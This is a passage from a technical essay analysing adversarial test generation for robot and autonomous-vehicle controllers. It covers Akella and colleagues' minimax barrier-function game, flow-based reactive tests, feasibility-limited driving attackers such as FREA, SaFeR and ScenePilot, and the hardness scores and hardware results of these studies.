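Either of two changes would repair the theorem. One is to allow only finitely many tests, since a finite list of scores always has a smallest entry. The other is to require that, for every permitted $d$, some input satisfies all the safety conditions by at least the same positive margin $\varepsilon$. The safety multipliers for any test then add up to at most the difference between the highest and lowest rates of progress, divided by $\varepsilon$. With one obstacle at least 0.175 metres away, the robot can retreat at 0.2 metres per second, so $\varepsilon$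 is at least 0.2. Its rate of progress ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the bound is 2. In the counterexample, the best available margin is $d$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the tester restricts $d$ to values of 0.01 or more, the margin is at least 0.01 and a hardest test exists, at $d = 0.01$.

Even without a repair, the tester can always find a test that is nearly as hard as possible. The measure never falls below $m$, so it has a greatest lower bound, and for any chosen distance, some test comes that close to it. Computers solve such problems only to within a tolerance anyway. In the counterexample, however, a program that rounded 0.001 down to zero would turn a nearly hardest test into one of the easiest.

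Akella repeats the argument about the multipliers in his thesis. In the abstract of their 2025 article, Akella and colleagues still describe the tests as provably realizable and maximally difficult. For continuous time, that claim needs one of the extra conditions above.

### Systems that move in steps

For a system that moves in steps, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, the payoff is the change in the goal function over one step:

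$$\Delta h^F(x,u,d) = h^F(f(x,u),d) - h^F(x,d)$$

An input is feasible if the next state is safe, that is, if $h^G_j(f(x,u),d) \ge 0$ for every $j$. This condition has no slope $\beta$, so the robot may go from a wide clearance to none in a single step. That suits a robot on a grid, which can always stop, but a vehicle with momentum might reach a safe state from which every further step leads to a crash.

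Linear programming no longer helps, because the next value of a barrier function need not be linear in the input. Akella and colleagues instead assume that there are finitely many inputs and tests. A hardest test then exists, because the tester compares the scores of finitely many inputs for each test and picks the lowest result from a finite list. This proof doesn't have the gap found in the continuous one.

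Akella and colleagues use the example of a 10-by-10 grid with one obstacle, where the robot can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. They build the barrier functions from a value assigned to each cell: 10 at the goal, −10 at the obstacle, and everywhere else the average of the values in the cells that the five actions lead to. A robot that picks its actions at random has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the goal before the obstacle from a cell with value 0, and a 75 per cent chance from a cell with value 5. Akella and colleagues raise the goal's value to 10.1 and lower the obstacle's to −10.1. They then subtract 10 from every value to get $h^F$ and add 10 to every value to get $h^G$, so that $h^F$ is positive only at the goal and $h^G$ is negative only at the obstacle.

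This choice avoids a weakness of plain distance. In the worked example with a slope of 100, an obstacle more than two millimetres beyond the minimum distance had no effect on the score. Random-walk values change across the whole grid when the obstacle moves, so distant positions also get different scores. But these values measure the prospects of a robot that wanders at random. An obstacle behind the robot lowers those prospects even if no sensible controller would go back there.

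### What the simulations checked

Akella and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each example. For the unicycle, they drew the robot's starting position and heading at random and solved the game for one obstacle. The solver reached the floor value of −5 every time by putting the obstacle on the robot. For the grid, they drew the robot's cell and the goal's cell at random, and the solver again found a minimiser in every trial by putting the obstacle on the goal.

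Both searches were easy. For a unicycle well inside the test area, the obstacle positions that leave it no safe input cover about 2 per cent of that area, so 200 random guesses would include at least one such position about 98 per cent of the time. On the grid, a program can try all 500 combinations of the 100 cells and five actions.

The trials confirm that the solver finds the minimum. They don't show that any controller fails, because each trial ended when the solver returned an obstacle position, before any controller ran.

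### The hardest moment and the hardest run

The difficulty measure scores a single instant or step. A test that is hardest at that moment may be easy over the whole run, as this small grid shows. R is the robot, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
.  .  .  .
.  #  #  .
R  .  #  G
#  .  #  .
#  .  #  .
#  .  #  .
#  .  .  .
```

The robot can leave its cell to the north or to the east. The northern route takes 7 moves and the eastern route, which winds round the bottom, takes 11. Suppose the tester can block either exit and measures progress by how many fewer rows and columns separate the robot from the goal, ignoring walls.

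| Obstacle | Best progress in the next move | Fewest moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 |
| East exit | 0 | 7 |
| North exit | 1 | 11 |

The tester who plays the one-step game blocks the east exit, because only a move east brings the robot closer to the goal. But the east exit leads to the longer route, so blocking it doesn't delay a well-planned run. Blocking the north exit would have forced the robot to make four extra moves. Solving the game again after each move doesn't correct the mistake, because once the robot has left to the north, neither exit is ahead of it.

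On the same grid, with the east exit blocked, staying put scores 0 and going north scores −1. The game's ideal robot always maximises its immediate progress, so it would stay at the start forever and fail a test that a robot with a map could pass in 7 moves.

Akella and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may be "locally difficult but not globally difficult". Fixing this without using the controller would require an inner maximisation over a whole sequence of inputs. For a robot with nonlinear dynamics, that problem is not convex, so it may have many local optima, and it can be hard to tell whether a solution exists. They accept tests that are hardest only at each instant because they can guarantee that such tests exist and still find them interesting. This choice is reasonable for an obstacle that has to respond to a moving robot within a fraction of a second.

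In later chapters of his thesis, Akella assesses behaviour over whole runs using statistical guarantees based on sampled runs. Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024) instead use a flow-based method to construct reactive tests from the temporal-logic specification, in *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic*.

### Looking several steps ahead

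For systems that move in steps, Akella and colleagues also give a version of the game that looks $N$ steps ahead. The tester chooses one $d$, the robot chooses a sequence of $N$ inputs, and the payoff is the change in $h^F$ from the present state to the final state. With finitely many sequences, a hardest test exists for the same reason as before.

In the small grid, looking far enough ahead changes the tester's choice. The table assumes the robot must avoid the obstacle at every step.

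| Steps ahead | Input sequences | Best progress, east exit blocked | Best progress, north exit blocked | Tester blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | East |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 1 | East |
| 6 | 15,625 | 2 | 1 | North |

A three-step lookahead is too short, because the northern route first leads away from the goal. After six steps, a robot on that route is one cell from the goal, while a robot that left to the east has moved at most one cell closer to it. With a six-step lookahead, the tester can therefore identify the north exit as the one to block.

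The feasible set in the 2023 paper does not require the robot to avoid the obstacle at every step, however. As printed, it is

$$\mathcal{U}^N(x,d) = \big\{\mathbf{u} \in \mathcal{U}^N : h^G_j\big(x^N_{\mathbf{u}}, d\big) \ge 0 \text{ for every } j\big\}$$

where $x^N_{\mathbf{u}}$ is the state after the last input. The robot may drive through the obstacle as long as it ends up somewhere safe. In the grid, it could then leave through a blocked north exit and still gain two cells in six moves. Both obstacle positions would score 2, and the tester would have no reason to prefer the harder one.

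The proof shows how this can happen. It treats $N$ steps as a single long step so that the one-step theorem applies, which leaves the intermediate states out of the model. Akella's thesis contains the same definition. Checking safety after every input corrects the problem. The set of sequences remains finite, so the existence result still holds.

The number of sequences is a more serious problem. With five actions it is $5^N$ for each test, so a tester who compares 100 obstacle positions must evaluate 500 combinations at $N = 1$, 12,500 at $N = 3$ and more than 1.5 million at $N = 6$. A grid allows a method that needs less computation, because many sequences lead to the same cell and a robot can reach at most 85 cells in six moves. The tester can keep a list of reachable cells and extend it one move at a time, discarding any cell that contains the obstacle, which also checks safety at every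 step. A robot that moves continuously rarely arrives at exactly the same state twice, so the method works only approximately.

Even with a longer horizon, the calculation assumes that the obstacle stays in one place for all $N$ steps. In a time-varying test, however, the tester solves the game again and may move the obstacle after the first step. To find the hardest run, the tester would have to plan a series of placements, accounting for the robot's possible replies to each.

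### Tests that alter the dynamics

The tester may also want to change the machine, for instance by simulating a weak motor. Akella and colleagues allow for this by letting the test parameters enter the model of the robot's motion:

$$\dot x = f(x,d) + g(x,d)\,u + Cd$$

Motor failures change $f$ and $g$, and the term $Cd$, where $C$ is a fixed matrix, represents increased or reduced friction. The difficulty measure is the same as before, but its rates of change are computed from the altered model.

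Suppose the motors deliver a fraction $d$ of their normal power, where $d$ is between 0.5 and 1. On an open floor, the robot's best progress is $0.2d$ metres per second, so the tester chooses half power and the measure falls to 0.1. An obstacle makes the task harder by removing inputs, whereas a weak motor makes every input less effective. Combining them doesn't always lower the measure further. With an obstacle 0.176 metres ahead, the safety condition already limits the robot to 0.1 metres per second, so halving its power doesn't change the measure.

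A weak motor can also leave a robot with no safe input while it is still clear of every obstacle. For example, suppose a boat is at the minimum allowed distance from a rock, and a current is pushing it towards the rock at 0.1 metres per second. At full power the boat can back away through the water at 0.2 metres per second, which is enough to hold its position. At 40 per cent power it can manage only 0.08, so the current carries it closer. A good controller could have avoided this by keeping further away from the rock.

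The term $Cd$ is a rough model of friction. For a given $d$, it pushes the robot at a constant rate even when the robot is standing still, more like a steady wind or current. A tester who wants drag that grows with speed can include it in $f(x,d)$ instead.

Akella and colleagues extend the existence theorem to these tests, with the added condition that $f$ and $g$ are continuous in $d$. A gradual loss of power satisfies this condition, but a brake that suddenly locks when $d$ crosses a threshold doesn't. Continuity is unnecessary if the tester works from a finite list of faults.

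For a continuous range of faults, the proof relies on the same bound on the multipliers. Suppose a robot can only drive forwards or backwards, and it is alongside a wall at the minimum distance, with its wheels misaligned by an angle $d$ towards the wall. With perfect alignment, it can drive forwards at full speed. With any misalignment, driving forwards immediately breaks the safety condition, so its best safe progress drops to zero. The multiplier therefore grows without limit as $d$ shrinks. A hardest test still exists in this example, even though the multipliers are unbounded. In all the examples in the 2023 paper, the tester only moves obstacles and doesn't change the robot's dynamics.

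## Keeping the tests passable

A tester needs tests that some controllers pass and others fail. When Akella and colleagues let the tester choose any obstacle position, the solver put the obstacle on top of the unicycle in one example and on the goal in the other. No controller could pass either test, so a tester learns nothing about a controller from its failure.

### Why an impossible test ranks highest

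The ranking is partly deliberate. Positions that leave the robot no safe input get a floor value below every other score, which explains the obstacle on the unicycle.

The robot fails for a different reason when the obstacle is on the goal. In the grid example, one cell can't hold both the goal's value of 10 and the obstacle's −10, so the paper sets every cell to zero when the two coincide. No move then changes the goal function, and the robot's best progress is zero. When they don't coincide, each cell's value is an average over the five actions, so at least one action leads to a higher value unless all five are equal. The tester therefore can't push the score below zero. The same convention makes the safety function positive in every cell, which removes the obstacle from the calculation. The result that the robot cannot succeed is correct, but it comes from the convention and not from the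 obstacle.

Akella and colleagues assume only that the robot can satisfy its specification in at least one arrangement of goal and obstacles. The tester is free to pick a different arrangement, which may not be passable.

### Minimum distances, permitted sets and obstacle speed

The minimum distance of 0.175 metres in the 2020 simulations keeps the obstacle off the robot, but not off the goal. The goal's radius was 0.02 metres, so an obstacle centred on it would cover it completely. A moving obstacle can also keep the robot circling the goal forever without violating the minimum distance.

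In 2023, Akella and colleagues replaced the single rule with a set of permitted tests that can depend on the robot's state and on time:

$$d \in \mathbb{D}(x,t)$$

The tester plays the same game but considers only positions in this set. The existence results still hold if every such set is compact, or finite for systems that move in steps. The tester must also keep each set nonempty, because an empty set is both compact and finite but contains no test. Whether a robot can pass the hardest permitted test depends entirely on how the tester defines the set.

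The paper's hardware test, in which two robots obstruct a quadruped, shows how a well-chosen set of obstacle moves can keep a test passable. The obstacles may head only for the corners of the quadruped's current one-metre grid cell. The quadruped must keep its centre 0.3 metres from theirs and come within 0.3 metres of a goal in the middle of a cell. Obstacles at two neighbouring corners leave a gap of 0.4 metres between their forbidden zones, and an obstacle at a corner stays outside the goal region. So once the obstacles have stopped at corners, the quadruped, which is modelled as a point, can still get through.

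The set does less to protect the quadruped's immediate safety. About 28 per cent of each cell lies within 0.3 metres of a corner, and if the quadruped is there, an obstacle that reaches that corner immediately breaks the specification. The printed formula also pairs the rounded coordinates wrongly. It gives the correct corners for the paper's example, a quadruped at $(0.3, 1.7)$, but for one at $(2.3, 0.7)$ it permits $(0,3)$, more than three metres away. The set that matches the description is $\{\lfloor x_1\rfloor,\lceil x_1\rceil\}\times\{\lfloor x_2\rfloor,\lceil x_2\rceil\}$.

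Permitted sets limit where an obstacle may go but not how fast it gets there. Adding the obstacle's position $o$ to the system's state, as Akella and colleagues suggest, fills that gap. The tester then chooses the obstacle's velocity instead of its position, for instance

$$\dot x = u, \qquad \dot o = v, \qquad \lVert v\rVert \le v_{\max}$$

The obstacle can no longer jump, and the rate of change of the safety barrier now includes the obstacle's motion. The tests are more realistic but still not passable, because even a very slow obstacle can drive to the goal and park there.

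### Passable at every moment, impossible over the run

Even a stricter rule requiring a route to the goal to stay open at all times isn't enough. In this grid, R is the robot, G is the goal, # is a wall, and A and B are doors.

```
.  .  G  .  .
A  #  #  #  B
R  .  .  .  .
```

The tester controls a panel that can close only one door at a time, so at least one door is always open. The robot needs four moves to reach the goal from its starting cell through door A, or eight through door B. Progress is the reduction in the number of moves left to the goal, counted as if both doors were open.

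At the start, only the move through door A brings the robot closer to the goal, so the one-step game closes A. The robot walks to the cell below door B, where only the move through B brings it closer, so the game closes B and opens A. When the robot turns back, A closes again. With any single arrangement held fixed, the robot could reach the goal in at most eight moves, but no controller can reach it in this game because the game always closes the door in front of the robot.

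A speed limit on the panel helps only if it is low enough. Suppose the panel slides along the wall. At one cell per move, it can keep pace with the robot and reach B at the same moment, but at half that speed it is only halfway to B when the robot walks through. To know whether a test is passable, the tester has to check the panel's whole strategy against everything the robot might do.

### Tests that cut edges in a graph

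*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, a thesis chapter adapted in part from the 2024 paper by Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, describes a method for constructing tests that keep a route to the goal open. The method models the robot as a graph whose nodes are states, such as grid cells, and whose edges are possible moves. The robot has its own objective, such as reaching the goal G. The tester has a second objective that the robot isn't given, such as seeing it cross rough ground. The tester blocks moves, removing edges from the graph, until every run that reaches the goal also meets the test objective.

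Suppose the cell above door B is rough ground. Cutting the edge into door A is enough, because every remaining route to the goal crosses the rough cell. Cutting the edges into both doors would also stop the robot from avoiding the rough ground, but it would leave no route to the goal. The routes are like pipes carrying water from the start to the goal. The cuts must stop all flow that bypasses the rough cell but leave some flow through it.

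To make obstacles react to what the robot has already done, the method combines the graph with automata, simple machines that record which parts of each objective the robot has completed. The resulting product graph contains a copy of each cell for each possible history. An edge can be missing in the copies where the robot hasn't yet crossed the rough ground and present in the copies where it has, so door A reopens once the robot has crossed. If the test objective is to visit two places in either order, the robot may meet different obstacles depending on which it visits first.

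The thesis first writes the choice of cuts as a Stackelberg game and then, because the game is hard to solve, as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns represent whether to cut each edge. The problem is NP-hard in the size of the product graph, so computation time can grow very quickly on larger maps. If the solver stops early, any feasible solution it has found is still a valid test. An optimal solution also avoids needless restrictions.

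A robot's designers may rely on several promises from the tester. The tester will not make a collision inevitable, for example by closing an edge after the robot has committed to it, and will not block every path to the goal. If the robot and the tester enter an endless cycle of responses, the robot will be able to leave it by another path. The panel in the two-door grid breaks this last promise, which is difficult to write into the robot's specification in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without clock times. Without it, a program that builds controllers from the specification would assume the worst possible tester and report that no controller can succeed.

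Graebener, Badithela and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated grids and in hardware with two quadrupedal robots. The tests used reactive obstacles and moving test agents, so the course of each test depended on what the robot did. They still always routed the robot through the intended situation, such as a low-fuel state or difficult terrain, while restricting it as little as possible.

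This is the strongest answer to the two-door trap, but it holds for the physical robot only if the lower-level controllers can carry out every move in the graph. The thesis also assumes, for simplicity, that the robot can reverse every move except the last one into a final state. That is nearly true of a walking robot but not of a car at speed. The tester must also decide in advance which behaviour is worth seeing, whereas the minimax game requires only the robot's own specification.

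### Limiting the other cars in a driving test

A fast car may be unable to avoid a crash well before it touches anything. Driving researchers therefore try to compute the set of states from which a collision is still avoidable. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, call this set the largest feasible region. Let $c(s)$ be positive when another vehicle is too close and −1 otherwise. Then

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t}\; c(s_t)$$

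is the worst moment of the future under the best driving policy $\pi$. If $V(s) \le 0$, some policy keeps the car clear at every later moment. Unlike the minimax game's inner problem, which considers one instant, this one considers the whole future.

Chen and colleagues train a neural network to approximate $V$, using recordings from several driving systems because one system's recordings would show only what that system can do. They then train an attacking car by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns rewards for reaching a point where the two cars could conflict, but only while the tested car is inside the region and would still be inside after the next step. Otherwise, the training favours actions that bring the tested car back into the region.

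They tested the attacker at intersections in two CARLA towns against a driving system called Expert. The baselines were an attacker trained without a feasibility limit and one that received a fixed penalty whenever the tested car left the region. The table gives collision rates and the paper's infeasible ratio as percentages.

| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
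|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5 | 35.6 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3 | 34.9 | 24.3 | 45.4 |
| FREA | 5.0 | 31.1 | 5.7 | 27.2 |

In Town05, collisions fell by almost 90 per cent while the infeasible ratio barely changed. Some of the missing collisions may well have been ones that a better driver would have avoided, which are the ones a tester is looking for. The limit did make the tests less dependent on the driver used to train the attacker. Without it, a driving system called PlanT crashed in 61 per cent of Town05 runs if the attacker had trained against Expert and in 45 per cent if it had trained against PlanT itself. With FREA, the figures were 10 and 9 per cent.

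*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of region but also restricts the attacker to plausible driving. A model trained on recorded traffic assigns probabilities to 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The attacker considers only the 20 most likely and chooses the one that brings it closest to the tested car without pushing that car out of the feasible region. If all 20 would push it out, the attacker chooses the least infeasible one.

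Their evaluation separates danger from impossibility better than a collision count can. First, the tested car replays its recorded path without reacting, and a crash shows that the attack is a real threat. Then a learned planner called Diffusion Planner drives the car, and avoiding the crash shows that the test had a solution. These are the results on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data:

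| Method | Crashes without reaction (%) | Solved by the planner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1 | 86.5 |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7 | 52.7 |
| FREA | 53.6 | 71.9 |
| ADV-BMT, with the most crashes | 91.5 | 32.4 |

The region lowers the danger of SaFeR's tests by fewer than 7 percentage points and raises the share that are solved by almost 34 points. But Cui and colleagues also used Diffusion Planner as one of the two drivers that supplied the region's data. The region may therefore reflect what this planner can handle, which would raise the solution rate. The 13.5 per cent of tests that the planner failed may be impossible, or the planner may have made mistakes on tests that could be passed.

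*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores those two explanations separately. A formula estimates whether a crash is still physically avoidable, and a neural network learns during the simulations how likely the current driver is to crash. The attacker tries to raise the risk score while keeping the physical score above a threshold. If the physical score falls below the threshold, or is about to, training switches to restoring it. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold to collect scenes at different distances from the physical limit.

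They describe FREA's region as dependent on the controller, but by definition it is not, because $V$ takes the best of all policies. The learned version does depend on which drivers produced the recordings, so the criticism is partly valid in practice.

On eight types of traffic scene in the SafeBench benchmark, three learned controllers crashed in an average of 89.3 per cent of ScenePilot's tests, against 83.1 per cent of those from ChatScene, the strongest baseline. These controllers are weak drivers that each receive four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their turning rate and whether a vehicle is in front. In 100 left-turn tests, TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in only 16 per cent with ScenePilot and 4 per cent with KING, an older method.

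Retraining gives better evidence that the tests were passable. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of the weak controllers on ScenePilot's scenes, then tested it on other routes with scenes pooled from the different generators. Its crash rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent after training on ChatScene's scenes. Most of these crashes were therefore avoidable, even for a controller with four inputs. Ruan and colleagues also found fewer physically invalid moments in ScenePilot's tests than in ChatScene's, but they measured validity with the same score that had guided their attacker.

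### Fixing the attack before the response

A feasible region says that an escape exists without producing one. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate the escape along with the attack. They start from an ordinary traffic scene and write the dangerous event as an STL specification, which a language model can draft from a description. Each clause has an owner, the only vehicle whose path the clause may change. For a car that brakes suddenly in front of the tested car, the main clause is, in simplified form,

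$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,(a < -3.5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[2.4,T]}\,(s < 0)$$

Here $a$ is the lead car's acceleration in metres per second squared, and $s$ is the separation between the two cars' outlines, which is negative when they overlap. The lead car must start to brake hard between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene and keep braking for a second, so that the tested car, if it carried on as before, would later hit the lead car.

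The program first finds this attack against a tested car that doesn't react. It then holds the attack fixed and looks for a response. The tested car must keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible, after which it may brake or steer. If the response satisfies its own clauses, it is a concrete example of how to pass the test.

Zeng and colleagues compared variants on 400 attempts from two collections of traffic scenes, using separate checks to decide which results were valid. The full method produced valid scenes in 71 per cent of attempts, against 57 per cent for a hand-tuned sum of objectives. When they let every clause move both vehicles, the rate fell to 1 per cent, because the easiest way to keep the tested car safe was to move the attacker out of its way, which cancelled the attack.

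They also tried solving for both vehicles at once while each clause still moved only its owner. The attacker then chased a car that was already escaping. In 41 per cent of the attempts to generate a cut-in, it hit the path the car would have taken without reacting, although the specification called for a dangerously small gap and no contact. Fixing the attack first reduced these collisions to at most 1 per cent of attempts. The overall rate of valid scenes fell only to 66 per cent when both vehicles were solved at once, so the order of solving matters much less than the ownership of clauses. Fixing the attack first is useful mainly because it preserves the type of danger the tester specified.

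The program computes the response using the attacker's future movements, which a real driver does not know. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked each valid scene with a simple driver that only brakes in its lane after the reaction delay. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenes and never needed to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, so the scenes were passable, but many were also easy. Even so, a learned planner called Flow Planner failed in 17 per cent of 100 generated scenes, compared with 2 per cent of the same scenes before the attack was added.

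Raising a constant in the specification makes the braking scenes harder. At the highest setting, the median braking needed rose from 0.5 to 2 metres per second squared. Flow Planner failed on 42 per cent of the scenes that remained valid, compared with 13 per cent at the default setting.

### When the feasibility model is wrong

All these limits depend on a model of what the robot or car can do. If the model overestimates this, some of the tests will be impossible to pass. Underestimating it rules out tests that a good controller could pass, including ones that would have exposed failures in worse controllers. The second error is more dangerous because a rejected test leaves no failed run to examine.

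Learned regions are prone to leaving out states from which a vehicle could still escape. To approximate the best policy from recordings, SaFeR's training penalises $V$ four times as heavily for being too high as for being too low. This pushes $V$ towards the value of the safest recorded action, but only partway. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state were safe, with a value of −1, and half led to a crash, with a value of about 16. The penalty is smallest at $V \approx 2.4$, and because this is positive, the method classifies the state as hopeless even though half the drivers escaped. With these numbers, about 80 per cent of the recorded actions would have to be safe before $V$ fell below zero. The real threshold will vary because a neural network also blends neighbouring states, but the region can easily exclude a state from which few drivers escaped.

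Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their learned region changes with the training settings, and they attribute this to limited data. More data would help with that instability, but it would not correct the bias in the example, which comes from the proportion of safe actions, not their number.

ScenePilot's formula can err in the opposite direction because it leaves out drivers' reaction time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, or 37 metres with the 0.6-second reaction delay that Zeng and colleagues use. If a stationary obstacle appears 30 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, the formula classifies the crash as avoidable, but a driver with that delay would hit the obstacle.

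Zeng and colleagues limit the tested car's braking to 4.5 metres per second squared, although they put the friction limit at 8. A crash that a driver could prevent by braking at 6 therefore counts as unavoidable in their model. In the main comparison, their final check also rejected 81 of the 284 scenes that the independent checks found valid. Of the 204 scenes it accepted, 203 were valid by the same checks.

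These errors are a good reason to keep rejected tests. A tester can run them too and record their results separately. If a controller crashes in a test with a known passing response, the crash counts against the controller. If nobody has found a passing response, the crash remains unexplained. A single success by any other controller of the same machine would prove that the test was passable.

This works for an attack with a fixed path but is harder when the obstacle reacts to the robot. In the two-door grid, a recording of the run would show the panel at A for the first four moves and then at B. According to the recording, a robot that had waited below A could have walked through on its fifth move, but in a live test the panel would have stayed at A. For a reactive test, the tester needs to find a strategy for the robot that still succeeds when the obstacle responds to it.

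## What the tests found on robots

In 2020, Akella and colleagues used the game to test small wheeled robots in simulations of the Robotarium. Their 2023 preprint reports using it to test a quadruped in the laboratory. Both kinds of robot violated their specifications. Neither study compared the game's obstacles with obstacles chosen in a simpler way, so it is unclear how much the game contributed to the violations.

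### Twenty simulated runs on the Robotarium

Each robot had to cross the arena to the point directly opposite its start without hitting another robot. Akella and colleagues fitted the barrier functions to twenty simulated demonstrations in which a single robot succeeded. They then ran twenty simulated tests in which a second robot served as the obstacle.

They modelled the tested robot as a single integrator, a point that can move in any direction at once, and had the game look two steps ahead:

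$$d^* = \arg\min_{\lVert d-x_0\rVert\,\ge\,0.175}\;\max_{u_1,\,u_2}\;\big[h_g(x_1)+h_g(x_2)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the robot's current position, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are its next two positions, and $h_g$ is the estimated goal function, 0.02 minus the distance to the goal. Both inputs must satisfy the obstacle's barrier condition, with a slope of 100. The payoff measures closeness to the goal rather than the rate of approach, but it still rewards progress because the current distance is fixed. Progress in the first step counts twice because it shortens both later distances.

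The safety check applies only at the start of each step. If a step lasted 0.03 seconds, a robot 5 millimetres outside the forbidden distance could drive forwards at 0.2 metres per second and end the step 1 millimetre inside it. Even the game's ideal robot could therefore break the specification slightly.

On an open floor, the solution is essentially the same point as in the one-step game, 0.175 metres ahead of the tested robot on the line to its goal. This point moved with the tested robot, so the second robot kept heading for a spot just in front of it. A run ended in a crash if the estimated obstacle function fell to zero.

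In a separate simulation with several robots, the game placed stationary obstacles and multiple crashes followed, but the paper gives no count. It also links to a video of an experiment that copies the single-robot set-up, but reports no scores or number of runs for it. All the figures from 2020 therefore come from simulation.

### What the two hardness scores measure

Akella and colleagues score each run with two averages over its recorded moments:

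$$H_g = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\big|\hat h_g(x_k)\big|, \qquad H_o = 1-\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\hat h_o(x_k)$$

The hats mark estimated functions that have been rescaled, so that $|\hat h_g|$ goes from 0 at the goal to 1 far away, and $\hat h_o$ goes from 0 at the forbidden distance to 1 at a wide clearance. Higher scores are meant to indicate harder runs.

| Score | Demonstrations | Tests |
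|---|---|---|
| Goal score $H_g$ | just below 0.4 | above 0.4 in all 20 |
| Safety score $H_o$ | about 0.7 | above 0.8 in all 20, and 1 in 7 of them |

The seven runs with a safety score of 1 are the crashes. A run could score 1 under the printed formula only if its clearance was zero at every recorded moment, which is impossible for robots that start apart. So either crashed runs were assigned a score of 1, or the plotted score differs from the formula.

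The paper describes $H_g$ as the average time spent outside the goal and concludes that the robot took longer to arrive in every test. But the formula averages distance, not time. Suppose a robot drives one metre at 0.1 metres per second, and its distances are divided by the starting distance:

| Run | Duration (s) | $H_g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | 10 | 0.50 |
| Waits 10 seconds at 0.1 m from the goal | 20 | 0.30 |
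| Crashes halfway | 5 | 0.75 |

The delayed robot takes twice as long and gets a lower score. The crashed robot gets the highest score because its run ends before it comes near the goal. A high $H_g$ in the seven crashes therefore partly reflects the crash itself, and in the other thirteen runs it doesn't show that the robot was delayed.

$H_o$ has a similar weakness. It measures average closeness to the obstacle, although the paper calls it the average time spent free of collisions. If clearance is scaled so that 2 metres equals 1, a second robot that follows harmlessly with 0.3 metres of clearance gives an $H_o$ of 0.85. Any obstacle that stays near the robot raises $H_o$, whether or not it makes the task harder, so the crash count is more informative.

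### The quadruped that cut corners

Akella and colleagues computed the obstacle positions offline for the hardware test, in which two robots obstructed the quadruped. As the quadruped crossed a five-metre square divided into grid cells, the two robots drove between the chosen cell corners. The safety limit was 0.3 metres between centres.

In both runs of the test, which had the same start, the quadruped tried to cut a corner between cells as an obstacle moved to that corner. The quadruped reacted slowly, and at about 20 seconds the safety function briefly became negative. The quadruped then corrected itself and continued. It kept cutting corners, which lowered the function again at about 45 seconds in one run and at about 60 and 70 seconds in the other, but the function stayed positive. The paper doesn't report whether the robots touched.

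The recorded margin shows that safety failed at about the same time in both runs, which suggests a repeatable weakness. A pass-or-fail count would show only two failures in two runs. The later dips in the margin show that cutting a corner did not always break the specification, so an engineer should also examine the obstacle's timing and the quadruped's reaction.

There are at least two possible repairs, a shorter reaction time and a wider planned gap. Suppose the quadruped passes 0.4 metres from an obstacle closing in at 0.25 metres per second, and takes 0.6 seconds to react. The gap shrinks by 0.15 metres before it responds, which puts it 5 centimetres inside the limit. Halving the reaction time would leave a margin of 2.5 centimetres, and planning to pass at 0.5 metres would leave a margin of 5 centimetres. To choose between them, the engineer would need to measure the time from the obstacle's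 first movement to the quadruped's first change of course.

The game doesn't model the delay or the obstacle's movement to its corner. The quadruped's failure is real, but it came from a slow response to a moving obstacle, so different corners might also have exposed it.

The model also gave the quadruped a generous top speed of 5 metres per second along each axis, enough to cross the whole square diagonally in one second. In one run, the real robot was still cutting corners after 70 seconds. At such a high top speed, the result depends heavily on the slope of the barrier condition, which the description of this test does not give. With a slope of 10, an obstacle at the corner towards the goal would limit a quadruped in the middle of its cell. With the slope of 100 used in 2020, the obstacle would have no effect until the quadruped was within about 0.37 metres of that corner, so until then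 every placement would be equally hard.

### The missing baseline

The twenty demonstrations in the 2020 study are a poor baseline for the crash count because Akella and colleagues used only successful runs, so none could contain a crash. The robot's crash rate in ordinary use is unknown.

The tests also introduced two changes together, an obstacle that headed towards the robot's path and a game that chose the obstacle's destination. A second robot driving at random might have caused some of the seven crashes, and one following a simple rule might have caused all of them. The quadruped study has no comparison runs, although they would have been easy to add. Two obstacles at different corners of a cell have only six possible placements, so a random choice would match the game's choice one time in six.

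The samples are also small. Seven crashes in twenty runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 59 per cent for the crash rate. Two quadruped runs from the same start are weak evidence about other starts. The 2020 study used the estimated barrier to determine what counted as a crash, so some of the seven may have involved no contact.

It is also hard to tell which part of the robot failed. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) models the Robotarium's robots as unicycles, which must turn before they can move sideways. A quarter turn at one radian per second takes 1.6 seconds, and an obstacle moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 31 centimetres in that time. The single-integrator model ignores this delay.

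They also describe a filter that adjusts the robots' inputs to prevent collisions when several share the arena. The 2020 paper does not say whether this filter was on. If it was adjusting both robots' inputs, it should have steered the obstacle away from collisions too, so the crashes would suggest a fault in the filter. If it was off, the crashes would not be evidence about how well the Robotarium's normal protection works.

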